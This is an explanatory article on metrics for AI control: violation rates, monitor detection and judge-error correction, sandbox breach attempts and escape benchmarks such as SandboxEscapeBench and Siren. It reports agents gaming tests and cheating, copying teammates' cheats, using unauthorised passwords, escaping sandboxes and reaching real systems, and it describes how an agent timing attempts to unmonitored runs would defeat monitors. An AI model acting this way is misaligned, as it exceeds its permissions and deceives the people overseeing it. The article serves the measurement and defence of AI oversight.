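# Metrics for AI control and containment, and how they fail when optimised

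## What control metrics are meant to measure

Control metrics are numbers that organisations use to judge how well they limit the AI agents they run. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a code editor, so it can delete a file or send a payment, while a plain chatbot can only write about doing so. Organisations surround agents with control measures, which are anything outside the model that prevents, detects or limits its harmful actions. They then count broken rules, attempts to escape containment, and bad behaviour caught by an automated monitor. They use these counts to judge the underlying risk, meaning the expected harm that the control measures exist to reduce, because nobody can measure that risk directly.

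Developers need control metrics because AI models produce more records than staff can read. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests, and the company looked for further cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found only the four serious incidents that the company already knew about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment by an outside research organisation, covers agents at work inside Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

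### One coding task

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to find and fix the cause of a failing test in the checkout code. The agent opens some files, runs the test, edits a function, runs the test again and reports back. A run is the whole sequence from the first instruction to the last action. It may contain five actions or five hundred, which matters when interpreting a rate "per run".

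The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. Anthropic's sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, allows reading and writing inside the project folder, allows reading elsewhere, and denies network access by default, according to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*. The operating system enforces those limits whatever the model tries to do.

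A policy is a set of stated rules about what the agent may do. The shop's policy might forbid using passwords that nobody gave the agent, editing the test so that it passes, and sending customer data anywhere. A sandbox can enforce the rule against sending data fairly well by closing the network. It can't stop the agent from editing the test, because the test is in the project folder, where the agent has permission to write.

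The shop needs a monitor for that. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags suspicious ones. Some monitors check each action before it runs, and others review the logs afterwards. In Claude Code, the user originally did this job, because the program asked for permission at each step. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each one. The company has since added an automatic mode, which catches roughly 83% of what it calls overeager behaviours before they execute.

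Suppose the test fails because it needs a database that the agent cannot reach. The agent finds a colleague's password in a configuration file and tries to log in with it. Nobody asked it to do this, and it need not be malicious, since it is trying to finish the job. The login attempt breaks the policy and is also a breach attempt, meaning an attempt by an agent to reach something outside its sandbox. If the login works, the breach attempt becomes an escape. A closed network would probably prevent that. Otherwise, the monitor might flag the login, and a person who saw the flag quickly enough could cancel the password before any customer record changed.

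### Capability, propensity and control

That story mixes three questions: whether the agent could do serious harm if it tried, whether it tends to try, and whether the control measures would stop it. Researchers call these capability, propensity and control, and often use "alignment" in place of propensity. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, treats capability, alignment and control as the three pillars of the traditional argument that a model is safe, and reports that this approach proved inadequate for current models. Part of the reason is that a developer can rely on the first pillar alone only when the model is too weak to do serious harm. According to Bowman, current models can already do a good deal that is frightening if they are not monitored.

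A single rate can't fully capture a model's propensity to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. This is a real finding about that model in that test, but the testers had deliberately left internet access on, the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off, and the task called for attack techniques from the start. The result is therefore no reason to expect the shop's coding agent to misbehave in a fifth of its runs. The rate also partly reflects capability, because a clumsier model might have strayed just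 as often without affecting anyone.

All four incidents in Anthropic's own search occurred in security tests where Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Whatever one concludes about the model's judgement, a barrier everyone assumed was in place did not exist. Even an accurate propensity score from the same tests would not have revealed the open connection.

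A model can be better aligned than its predecessors and still pose more overall risk. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged Claude Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable, including at working around restrictions, and people gave it more autonomy.

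### Expected harm as a product

A simple product keeps the questions apart:

**expected harm = runs × chance of an attempt per run × chance it gets through × chance it is not stopped in time × harm when it is not**

An attempt here is any step by the agent towards a seriously harmful outcome, whether or not the agent understands that the outcome is harmful. Each chance after the first is conditional on what came before, so "gets through" means the share of attempts that get past the sandbox and any monitor able to block an action, and "not stopped in time" applies only to the attempts that got through. If the shop counts runs per month and measures harm in pounds, the result is an expected loss in pounds per month.

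| Factor | Metrics that people use to estimate it | Question it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Usage logs | How much the agent is used |
| Chance of an attempt per run | Policy violation rate; breach attempts per run | Propensity |
| Chance it gets through | Escapes as a share of breach attempts; misses by a blocking monitor | Control, against the agent's capability |
| Chance it is not stopped in time | Detection rate; coverage; anomaly detection rate; response time | Control, against the agent's capability |
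| Harm when it is not | Severity ratings; an inventory of what the agent can reach | Capability and control |

The policy violation rate is the share of runs, actions or responses that a human or machine judge finds to break a stated rule. The detection rate is the share of real violations that a monitor flags. Coverage is the share of the agent's activity that the monitor examines. An anomaly is activity that departs from a learned or stated baseline of normal activity. The false alarm rate, which has no row of its own, is the share of harmless runs that a monitor flags. A high false alarm rate raises the fourth factor, because people who spend the day on harmless alerts reach the real one late.

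Capability has no row of its own either. It affects the last three factors, since a more skilful agent gets past more barriers, hides better and does more damage once it is past them. A capability test therefore gives an idea of how bad those factors could become, but doesn't estimate any of them.

Measurement is thinnest in the last row. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those had a principled basis for where they drew the lines. A pass-or-fail rate counts an agent that leaves a file in the wrong folder the same as one that wipes the customer database.

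Even the first two factors are inaccurate if the test tasks differ from the real ones. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's rate of failing to refuse a kind of request by how often people actually make it. Their example is an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on the second kind. In a collection of real conversations, however, sexual requests had a prevalence of 5.93%, against 0.05% for self-harm. Exposure, the product of the two rates, is therefore about 800 times as high for sexual content. (This ratio is calculated from the paper's inputs, which give a larger product for sexual content than the paper prints.) An agent's violation rate needs the same correction before anyone multiplies it by the number of real runs in a month.

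### Other ways to cut up the same risk

Safety engineers commonly express risk as severity times likelihood. Anthropic's engineers similarly consider how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. They call the potential damage the blast radius, and note that it grows as models gain abilities and access. The April risk update splits likelihood into the chance that the model attempts the harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds.

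Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses misalignment risk using three factors: the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. The company applies them separately to known misalignment, to unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of inputs ("pervasive"), and to unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances ("context-dependent"). Known misalignment has a high probability because examples exist, so the case for low risk must rest on the other two factors. For pervasive misalignment, the case depends almost entirely on the probability, which Anthropic considers very low. The company claims only that the resulting harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

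Anthropic's estimate resembles the five-factor product less closely than it first appears. In the August report, "occurrence" is about whether a form of misalignment exists in the model, while the second factor above is the rate of attempts per run. Anthropic's middle term must therefore include the number of runs and the frequency of attempts, as well as severity. Its "fraction unmitigated" covers both getting through and not being stopped in time, although the report describes blocking measures separately from monitoring that reads the logs later. Anthropic also estimates only catastrophic harm from misalignment, which leaves out honest mistakes, even though a shop can lose its customer database through an honest mistake too.

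The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the three-way factoring an accounting identity, acceptable "if you could measure these things". The same objection applies to the five-factor product. An identity cannot be false, but it supplies no numbers. It is more useful for bookkeeping, because someone who claims that risk has fallen has to say which factor fell and what happened to the others. Outside checking of the numbers is also at an early stage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

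### When the agent can choose its moment

Multiplying five averages gives the right answer only if the factors do not move together. Write *a* for the chance of an attempt in a given run and *u* for the chance that an attempt in that run would go unstopped. The expected number of unstopped attempts per run is the average of *a* × *u*, and

average of (*a* × *u*) = (average *a*) × (average *u*) + covariance of *a* and *u*.

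The covariance is positive when attempts cluster in the runs where the control measures are weakest. For example, a monitor might read four runs in five and stop every attempt it reads, while the agent makes an attempt in one run per thousand. If the attempts are spread evenly, one run in 5,000 contains an unstopped attempt. If they all fall in the unread fifth, the figure rises to one in 1,000 and the company records no attempts, even though the coverage and the true rate of attempts are the same.

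This can happen even if the agent isn't patiently scheming. Anthropic describes how the circumstances that trigger rare misaligned actions could also happen to offer a good opportunity for harm, which it expects "to be rare, but possible". Control measures can also interfere with one another. When Anthropic put its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one), the isolation also kept out the security software that corporate customers use to watch for intrusions. The change made it harder for an action to get through, but also made any that did less likely to be noticed.

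Deliberate timing would weaken the argument more. Part of the August case for low risk is that a model bent on harm would probably need many attempts, many of those would happen where monitors look, at least one would be caught, and staff would then act. This reasoning depends mostly on repeated attempts, so it would fail for a model that waited for one unobserved opportunity. Anthropic's answer is a separate claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Mowshowitz thinks that is probably true for now and will become less true, and points out that the model's own confidence that nobody is testing it could be what triggers bad behaviour. If so, an attempt rate from tests would be a poor guide to the runs that matter.

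### Measures, proxies and targets

The same number can be used for different purposes. For example, a log can give an exact count of Claude Code's permission requests. When that count is used to measure how often the program interrupts its user, it is as accurate as the log.

A manager who treats the count as a sign of how closely people supervise the agent is using it as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. It is a poor proxy, because users approved 93% of the requests. How a proxy relates to the underlying harm has to be determined empirically, and the relationship may not be proportional. Yu and colleagues remark that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm the model does.

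The number of permission requests becomes a target once someone benefits from changing it. Anthropic reduced permission requests by 84% by introducing a sandbox, which let the agent work freely inside a firm boundary. A team with a bonus for fewer requests could have achieved the same reduction by automatically approving risky commands, and the two changes would look the same on a chart of requests per day. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

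### An invented deployment

A hypothetical company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a month, of which 100 contain a serious violation, such as altering customer records with a password that nobody gave the agent. A run with several violations counts once, and it counts even if nobody noticed them. The figure of 100 is invented because no real company knows its own. The base rate, which is the share of all runs that contain a real violation, is 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001, or one run in 10,000.

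## Policy violation rates

The invented deployment has a policy violation rate of 0.01%. Someone else could study the same agents in the same month and report 12% or 0.0004% without making an arithmetic error, because the rate depends on the rule, the unit counted, the pool of activity sampled, the judge, and the weight given to severity. The table changes one of these five choices at a time, and all its figures are invented.

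| Choice changed | What the company counts | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs with a serious violation, in all ordinary traffic, with every violation found | 0.01% |
| Rule | Runs with any breach, however minor (20,000 runs) | 2% |
| Unit | Actions, at 50 per run, with two bad actions in each violating run | 0.0004% |
| Unit | Users, of whom there are 10,000, with each violation affecting a different one | 1% |
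| Pool | 500 test runs designed to tempt the agent, 60 of them with a serious violation | 12% |
| Judge | Runs flagged by an automated judge that makes some mistakes | 0.51% |
| Severity | Only violations that do irreversible damage (5 of the 100) | 0.0005% |

### The rule and the unit

Much of the recent evidence comes from tests of cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts, and defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach a goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI tested did this some of the time.

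CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, distinguished successful cheating from failed attempts when it searched its old test logs in 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string, it found only four solutions that agents had taken from the internet. But all 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing had tried to guess the string on at least one puzzle, and none guessed correctly. The number of successes is needed to judge whether cheating has inflated a test score, while the attempts are better evidence of a model's propensity to cheat, provided that the rules forbid guessing.

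A violation rate depends as much on the unit counted as on the rule. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles and audited every transcript. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheated passes therefore made up 15.4% of all runs and 37.1% of passes, while 21 of the 22 models (95%) cheated at least once.

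A violation rate measured per attempt rather than per attacker can hide the risk that determined attackers pose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, includes contests in which people try to make models break their rules. In one set of results, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once.

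### The pool, the judge and severity

Testers use three main kinds of input: hostile prompts from people trying to cause a violation, tempting scenarios with no attacker where breaking a rule is the easiest or only way to finish the task, and ordinary traffic, which is what users actually ask for. Only ordinary traffic gives a direct estimate of how often violations happen in use, so Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an observed frequency, not a probability.

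Small changes to a test can greatly affect the violation rate. Kouremetis reports that when Dreadnode told the models not to cheat and spelled out the consequences, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% on the study's measure of propensity, although four models cheated more. Testers also search for situations that make a model misbehave, and they may search more successfully for one model than for another. Anthropic cautions that this might partly explain the differences between models in its own audits.

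Audits are hard to compare for the same reason. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with an earlier US government finding of cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, a more than hundredfold difference. But the earlier figure is a share of all logs, so the better comparison is with 15.4%. The government's logs also came from older models. Some of the remaining gap may be cheating that the earlier judge missed, but we can't tell how much from the two figures alone.

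A judge may be a person, a fixed program or another AI model. AISI used an AI monitor, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it against cases of cheating that people had already identified. The monitor may still miss some cheating, so AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. Asking the agent cannot replace monitoring, because the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

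Weighting by severity can change the result even when everyone agrees on the violations. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of them, minor in 38.1%, significant in 17.1% and severe in 3.4%. If these four levels get weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the severe reports make up 7% of the weighted total. With weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100, they make up 62%. Neither set of weights is inherently correct, so a severity-weighted rate is hard to interpret unless its publisher also gives the weights and the unweighted counts.

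### Prevalence and enforcement counts

Companies often publish enforcement counts, meaning the number of violations they caught and acted on. These counts depend on how many violations the monitor catches as well as how many occur, so switching the monitor off would reduce the count to zero. Suppose a company's monitor catches 40 of 100 violating runs in one month. The company then improves both the agent and the monitor, and the next month the monitor catches 72 of 90 violating runs. The enforcement count has risen by 80%, although the number of violations has fallen by 10%.

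The base rate, also called prevalence, includes violations that nobody catches. Social media platforms have long faced the same difficulty, because the number of videos they remove grows with the skill of their moderators. YouTube therefore also publishes a violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Reviewers judge the videos in a random sample of views, so the result doesn't depend on what the automatic filters caught. Counting views also gives more weight to videos that more people watched.

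A company could do the same with agents by drawing runs at random, including runs that no monitor flagged, and having someone examine each one carefully. The user reports collected by Reward Hacking in the Wild can't replace such a sample, because they have no denominator and their number rises when more people use agents or are more willing to report problems.

Violations are so rare that a random sample must be very large to include more than a few. A sample of 10,000 runs from the invented deployment would contain one violation on average, and quite often none. The company can find more violations with the same number of reviews by sampling suspicious-looking runs more heavily, then weighting each sampled run by the inverse of its chance of selection. A run with a one-in-200 chance, for example, counts as 200 runs. The resulting estimate is unbiased if the judge makes no mistakes. But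 *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which covers AI labelling of online content, warns that a labeller may do worse on exactly the items that look riskiest or reach the most people. Correcting for the judge's mistakes with error rates measured on a convenient set of examples would then give the wrong estimate.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

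Let θ be the true violation rate, *d* the judge's detection rate and *f* its false alarm rate. The apparent rate *p* is the share of runs the judge flags, counting both the violations it catches and the clean runs it flags by mistake.

*p* = *d* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ)

Suppose the invented company's judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean runs. It flags 90 of the 100 violating runs and about 5,000 of the 999,900 clean ones. The apparent violation rate is about 5,090 in a million, or 0.51%, which is 51 times the true rate of 0.01%.

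To recover the true rate, collect the terms in θ, which gives *p* = *f* + (*d* − *f*) × θ, and rearrange:

**θ = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)**

With the numbers above, the corrected rate is (0.50895% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%) = 0.01%, which matches the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the corrected figure with a confidence interval.

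The correction works well on paper because the company in the example knows its false alarm rate exactly. If it has slightly misjudged that rate, the same 5,090 flags lead to very different conclusions:

| False alarm rate the company assumes | Corrected estimate of violating runs per million |
|---|---|
| 0.45% | 658 |
| 0.49% | 212 |
| 0.50% (correct) | 100 |
| 0.505% | 44 |
| 0.51% | −12 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point can double the estimate or make it negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to comparisons between reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero. This is sensible because a share can't be negative, but the resulting zero doesn't prove that nothing happened.

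Calibrating the judge on more runs improves the estimate only slowly. The company would have to test the judge on about 500,000 runs known to be clean to get the typical sampling error in the false alarm rate down to 0.01 percentage points, which is still as large as the true violation rate. Even if the company knew the false alarm rate exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by about 70 from month to month through chance alone, which would move the corrected estimate by about 80 runs.

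*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge barely distinguishes violations from clean runs, because the denominator is then small. For example, if a judge flags 20% of violations and 10% of clean runs, the denominator is 0.1, so any error in the apparent rate becomes ten times as large in the corrected rate. If a judge flags nothing, the formula can't give a useful estimate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges for agents that handle transactions, the judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect and reported none in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative.

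For rare violations, checking the flags is usually better than correcting the total. If careful readers went through the company's 5,090 flagged runs, they would confirm 90 violations. Dividing by the detection rate of 90% gives an estimate of 100. If the company wrongly believed that the detection rate was 80%, it would get 113, which is a tolerable error. The false alarm rate no longer matters, as long as the readers are right. The company still has to find out what the judge misses, which requires a set of violations that it knows about by some other means.

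### What Gray Swan's tracker can rank

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with results for 20 models on a test of cheating. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

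OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, and four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

These results are good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more than Claude Opus 5.5 in situations of this kind. All the models faced the same scenarios, and the gap is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. The order of models with similar scores is much less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of the best Gemini 4 model. A judge with the false alarm rate from the invented deployment would also affect low scores proportionally far more than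 high ones. The correction would change 0.8% to about 0.3%, and 62.8% to about 70%.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide how an agent fails. An agent scores 4% if it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others, but also if it cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A developer could probably fix the first problem or keep the agent out of that situation, while the second agent might cheat anywhere. Faisal's article obscures this difference by saying that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios. The figure can't be a share of scenarios, because 0.8% of 25 is only 0.2.

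The ranking also doesn't carry over to other hazards. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The percentages don't predict how often an agent will cheat in a company's ordinary work, where tempting situations may be much rarer than in the test. Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest, because AI developers also buy private evaluations from it. It covers the cost of the public tests on its own and has a written policy on such conflicts.

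### Agents that can see each other's work

Most tests of cheating examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that build on each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether rates measured on lone agents still hold in teams. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

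Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did. After agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, although the model and the rule were the same. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

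A low rate for lone agents therefore gives a team limited protection. If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, 69% of such teams would contain at least one cheat in the first round, and the automatic check would mark it as accepted. After that, the 94% is the better guide. (This is a rough calculation, because agents facing the same problem are likely to behave alike.)

A team's rate is not always 13 times a lone agent's, however. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The wording of the instructions also affected cheating, even without influence from other agents. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose to 30% on one problem, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The tasks were all programming problems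 with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The study gives strong evidence that a team's rate can differ greatly from a lone agent's, but a company would have to measure its own teams to find out by how much.

### Keeping the rules and doing the work

An agent that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero. It would also get a perfect score on Vaid's problems, where the right response to a faulty test was to stop. At the online shop, it would fix none of the bugs in the checkout code. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how much useful work an agent does on tasks it can finish within the rules.

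Dreadnode's tests of hacking skill combine the two by counting only the puzzles that a model passed without cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the full paper on those tests, calls this the solve rate and recommends reporting it alongside the pass rate. An agent that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that passes only by cheating. The average model's drop from a 41.5% pass rate to a 26.1% solve rate shows how much of its apparent ability came from breaking the rules. The solve rate is also a check on stricter instructions, since reducing cheating is worth less if the model also solves fewer puzzles honestly.

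A combined score can still favour the wrong agent. Consider three invented agents that each attempt the same 100 tasks:

| Agent | Tasks finished | Finished within the rules | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| Eager | 85 | 72 | 15 |

The eager agent has the best combined score despite committing fifteen times as many violations as the cautious one, because a violation lowers the score no more than an honest failure does. That may be acceptable for a hacking puzzle, where the harm from cheating is a misleading test result. For an agent with access to customer records, the shop would need to see all three columns and decide how many finished tasks could make up for one more violation.

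## Sandbox breach attempts and escapes

Breach attempts and escapes are two stages in a longer sequence that runs from looking for weaknesses in a sandbox to misusing what is outside it. An agent can move through these stages without hostile intent. For example, Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task.

In the table below, the online shop's agent needs a software library to fix the checkout code, and its sandbox is supposed to block downloads.

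| Step | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Looks for the sandbox's limits or weaknesses | Lists the network connections it has |
| Breach attempt | Tries to reach something outside | Requests the library over a connection meant for something else |
| Escape | Succeeds in reaching it | Receives the library |
| Use of what lies outside | Relies on, or changes, what it has reached | Installs the library |
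| Unjustified use | Uses it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows | Copies real customer records to use as test data |

An agent may skip steps. It can attempt a breach without probing first, and if someone has left the network open, it can use resources outside the sandbox without having escaped.

### Hard cases

Some actions are hard to place on the ladder because the log doesn't show what the agent knew or was trying to do. Suppose the shop's agent reads a configuration file outside the project folder. Claude Code's default sandbox allows this, so the agent has not tried to reach anything outside the sandbox. It is doing ordinary work if it is looking for the address of the test database, but probing if it is trying to find out how the sandbox is set up. The log entry is the same in both cases, so a count of probing depends on how a judge interprets the agent's reasoning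 or its next steps.

An open network path is also difficult because the boundary a sandbox's operator intended can differ from the one the computer enforces. If the operator forgot to close the network, an agent that downloads a file crosses the intended boundary without bypassing any restriction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reserves "escape" for cases where a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox, and treats an open path as a misconfiguration. This distinction is sensible because the two problems need different fixes.

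The agent's instructions also affect how to judge its behaviour. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent that goes online despite the first wording has disobeyed an instruction. The second wording describes the environment, so an agent that finds a working connection might conclude that the description is wrong or that the internet it sees is simulated.

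An agent's first request for a blocked library counts by definition as a breach attempt, but it is harmless if nobody told the agent that downloads were forbidden. Repeating the request after a timeout may also be harmless, since networks fail. It is more worrying if the agent reads a message saying that downloads are forbidden and then looks for another route. A log should therefore separate first attempts from attempts that follow an explicit refusal.

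### Why a raw count is ambiguous

The number of breach attempts in a log is a product of three things:

**recorded attempts = runs with an attempt × tries per such run × share of tries logged**

Suppose that 300 of the invented deployment's million monthly runs include breach attempts, most of them harmless. The agent makes four attempts in each of these runs. The log records only blocked requests, so it captures half of the attempts. The other rows change one thing at a time.

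| Situation | Runs with an attempt | Tries per run | Share logged | Recorded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 4 | 50% | 600 |
| Agent more inclined to reach outside | 600 | 4 | 50% | 1,200 |
| Better logging | 300 | 4 | 100% | 1,200 |
| Tighter sandbox, which provokes more retries | 300 | 8 | 50% | 1,200 |
| Network left open, so the first try succeeds | 300 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

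The number of recorded breach attempts rises when the agent behaves worse, but also when the company improves its logging or its sandbox. It falls to zero when the sandbox stops working, so a manager with a target of fewer breach attempts could meet it by giving the agent unrestricted network access.

Counting runs with at least one attempt removes the effect of retries. The company can estimate what share of attempts its log captures by making some itself and checking how many appear. It also needs to record successful connections, because a log of only refused ones won't show that the network is open. Even then, the raw count can change when the response to attempts changes. In August 2026 Anthropic described a new classifier for its internal tests that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task prevents retries, so the number of attempts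 would fall even if the model were just as inclined to make them.

### SandboxEscapeBench: can the agent get out?

Testing how well a sandbox holds requires an agent that is trying to escape. AISI released such a test, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 tasks in which an agent has to break out of a container. A container is a common type of sandbox that separates programs but lets them share the kernel, the core of the host computer's operating system.

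Each task contains a deliberate weakness of a known type. Four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the software that runs each container, and six in the kernel. The container sits inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes is still cut off from real systems. The agent succeeds if it retrieves a secret string stored in the virtual machine, outside the container. It is told to escape but not which weakness to look for. There is no monitor, so the agent doesn't need to hide its attempts.

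In the first round, each model attempted each task five times, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The largest models did well on tasks a security professional would finish in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle difficulty level, and no model solved any task at the two hardest levels. Across all tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%.

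More computing helped. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget *T*:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log *T*

Each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, until the rate approached its ceiling. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them. The pattern holds for the tasks as a group, but a single weakness may behave differently. A sandbox that survives a test with a small budget may still fail against an attacker with a larger one.

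These scores soon went out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. Marchand and colleagues conclude that it saturates the public benchmark, meaning the benchmark can no longer measure further improvement. But its 100% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 50%, because the 100% is the share of tasks solved at least once and the 50% is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Mythos Preview also had 40 times the token budget. It failed 14 times, so if it made five attempts at each of the 18 tasks, its success rate was about 84%, which is still a large improvement.

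In all 14 failures, the agent crashed the sandbox. The benchmark scores a crash as a failed escape because, in real use, a crash would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything more. This scoring is reasonable for a measure of escapes, but a crash can still do damage if other people's work depends on the same machine.

A model that is able to escape may still get a low score. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of attempts, far less often than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Reluctance may also explain part of the low score. In the transcripts, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its runs contained wording that resembled a refusal. Different instructions might remove this reluctance.

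The benchmark also doesn't measure how well agents find new weaknesses. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful breakout in the first round used a weakness that was already public. Operators can remove such weaknesses by configuring containers correctly and installing security updates promptly. Marchand and colleagues still advise developers to treat a plain container as insufficient protection.

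### Siren: does the agent choose to leave?

SandboxEscapeBench tells the agent to escape, whereas Siren, a test that Anthropic published in November 2026, only gives it a reason to. In Siren, the agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Anthropic now runs the test on new Claude models before deployment.

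Siren uses 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, all inside a hardened outer one. The bait may be a file, a password or a simulated internet service. The instructions may add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure, but they never permit the agent to leave. Combining these elements produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Anthropic ran six models through them without the safeguards it adds to its products.

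*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the three outcomes that Siren records. The agent may reach outside, which includes unsuccessful attempts, may use what it finds there, and may do so without reasonable authorisation. Anthropic calls the third outcome misaligned use, which the ladder above lists as unjustified use. The outcomes are nested, so every case of unjustified use also counts as use and as reaching outside.

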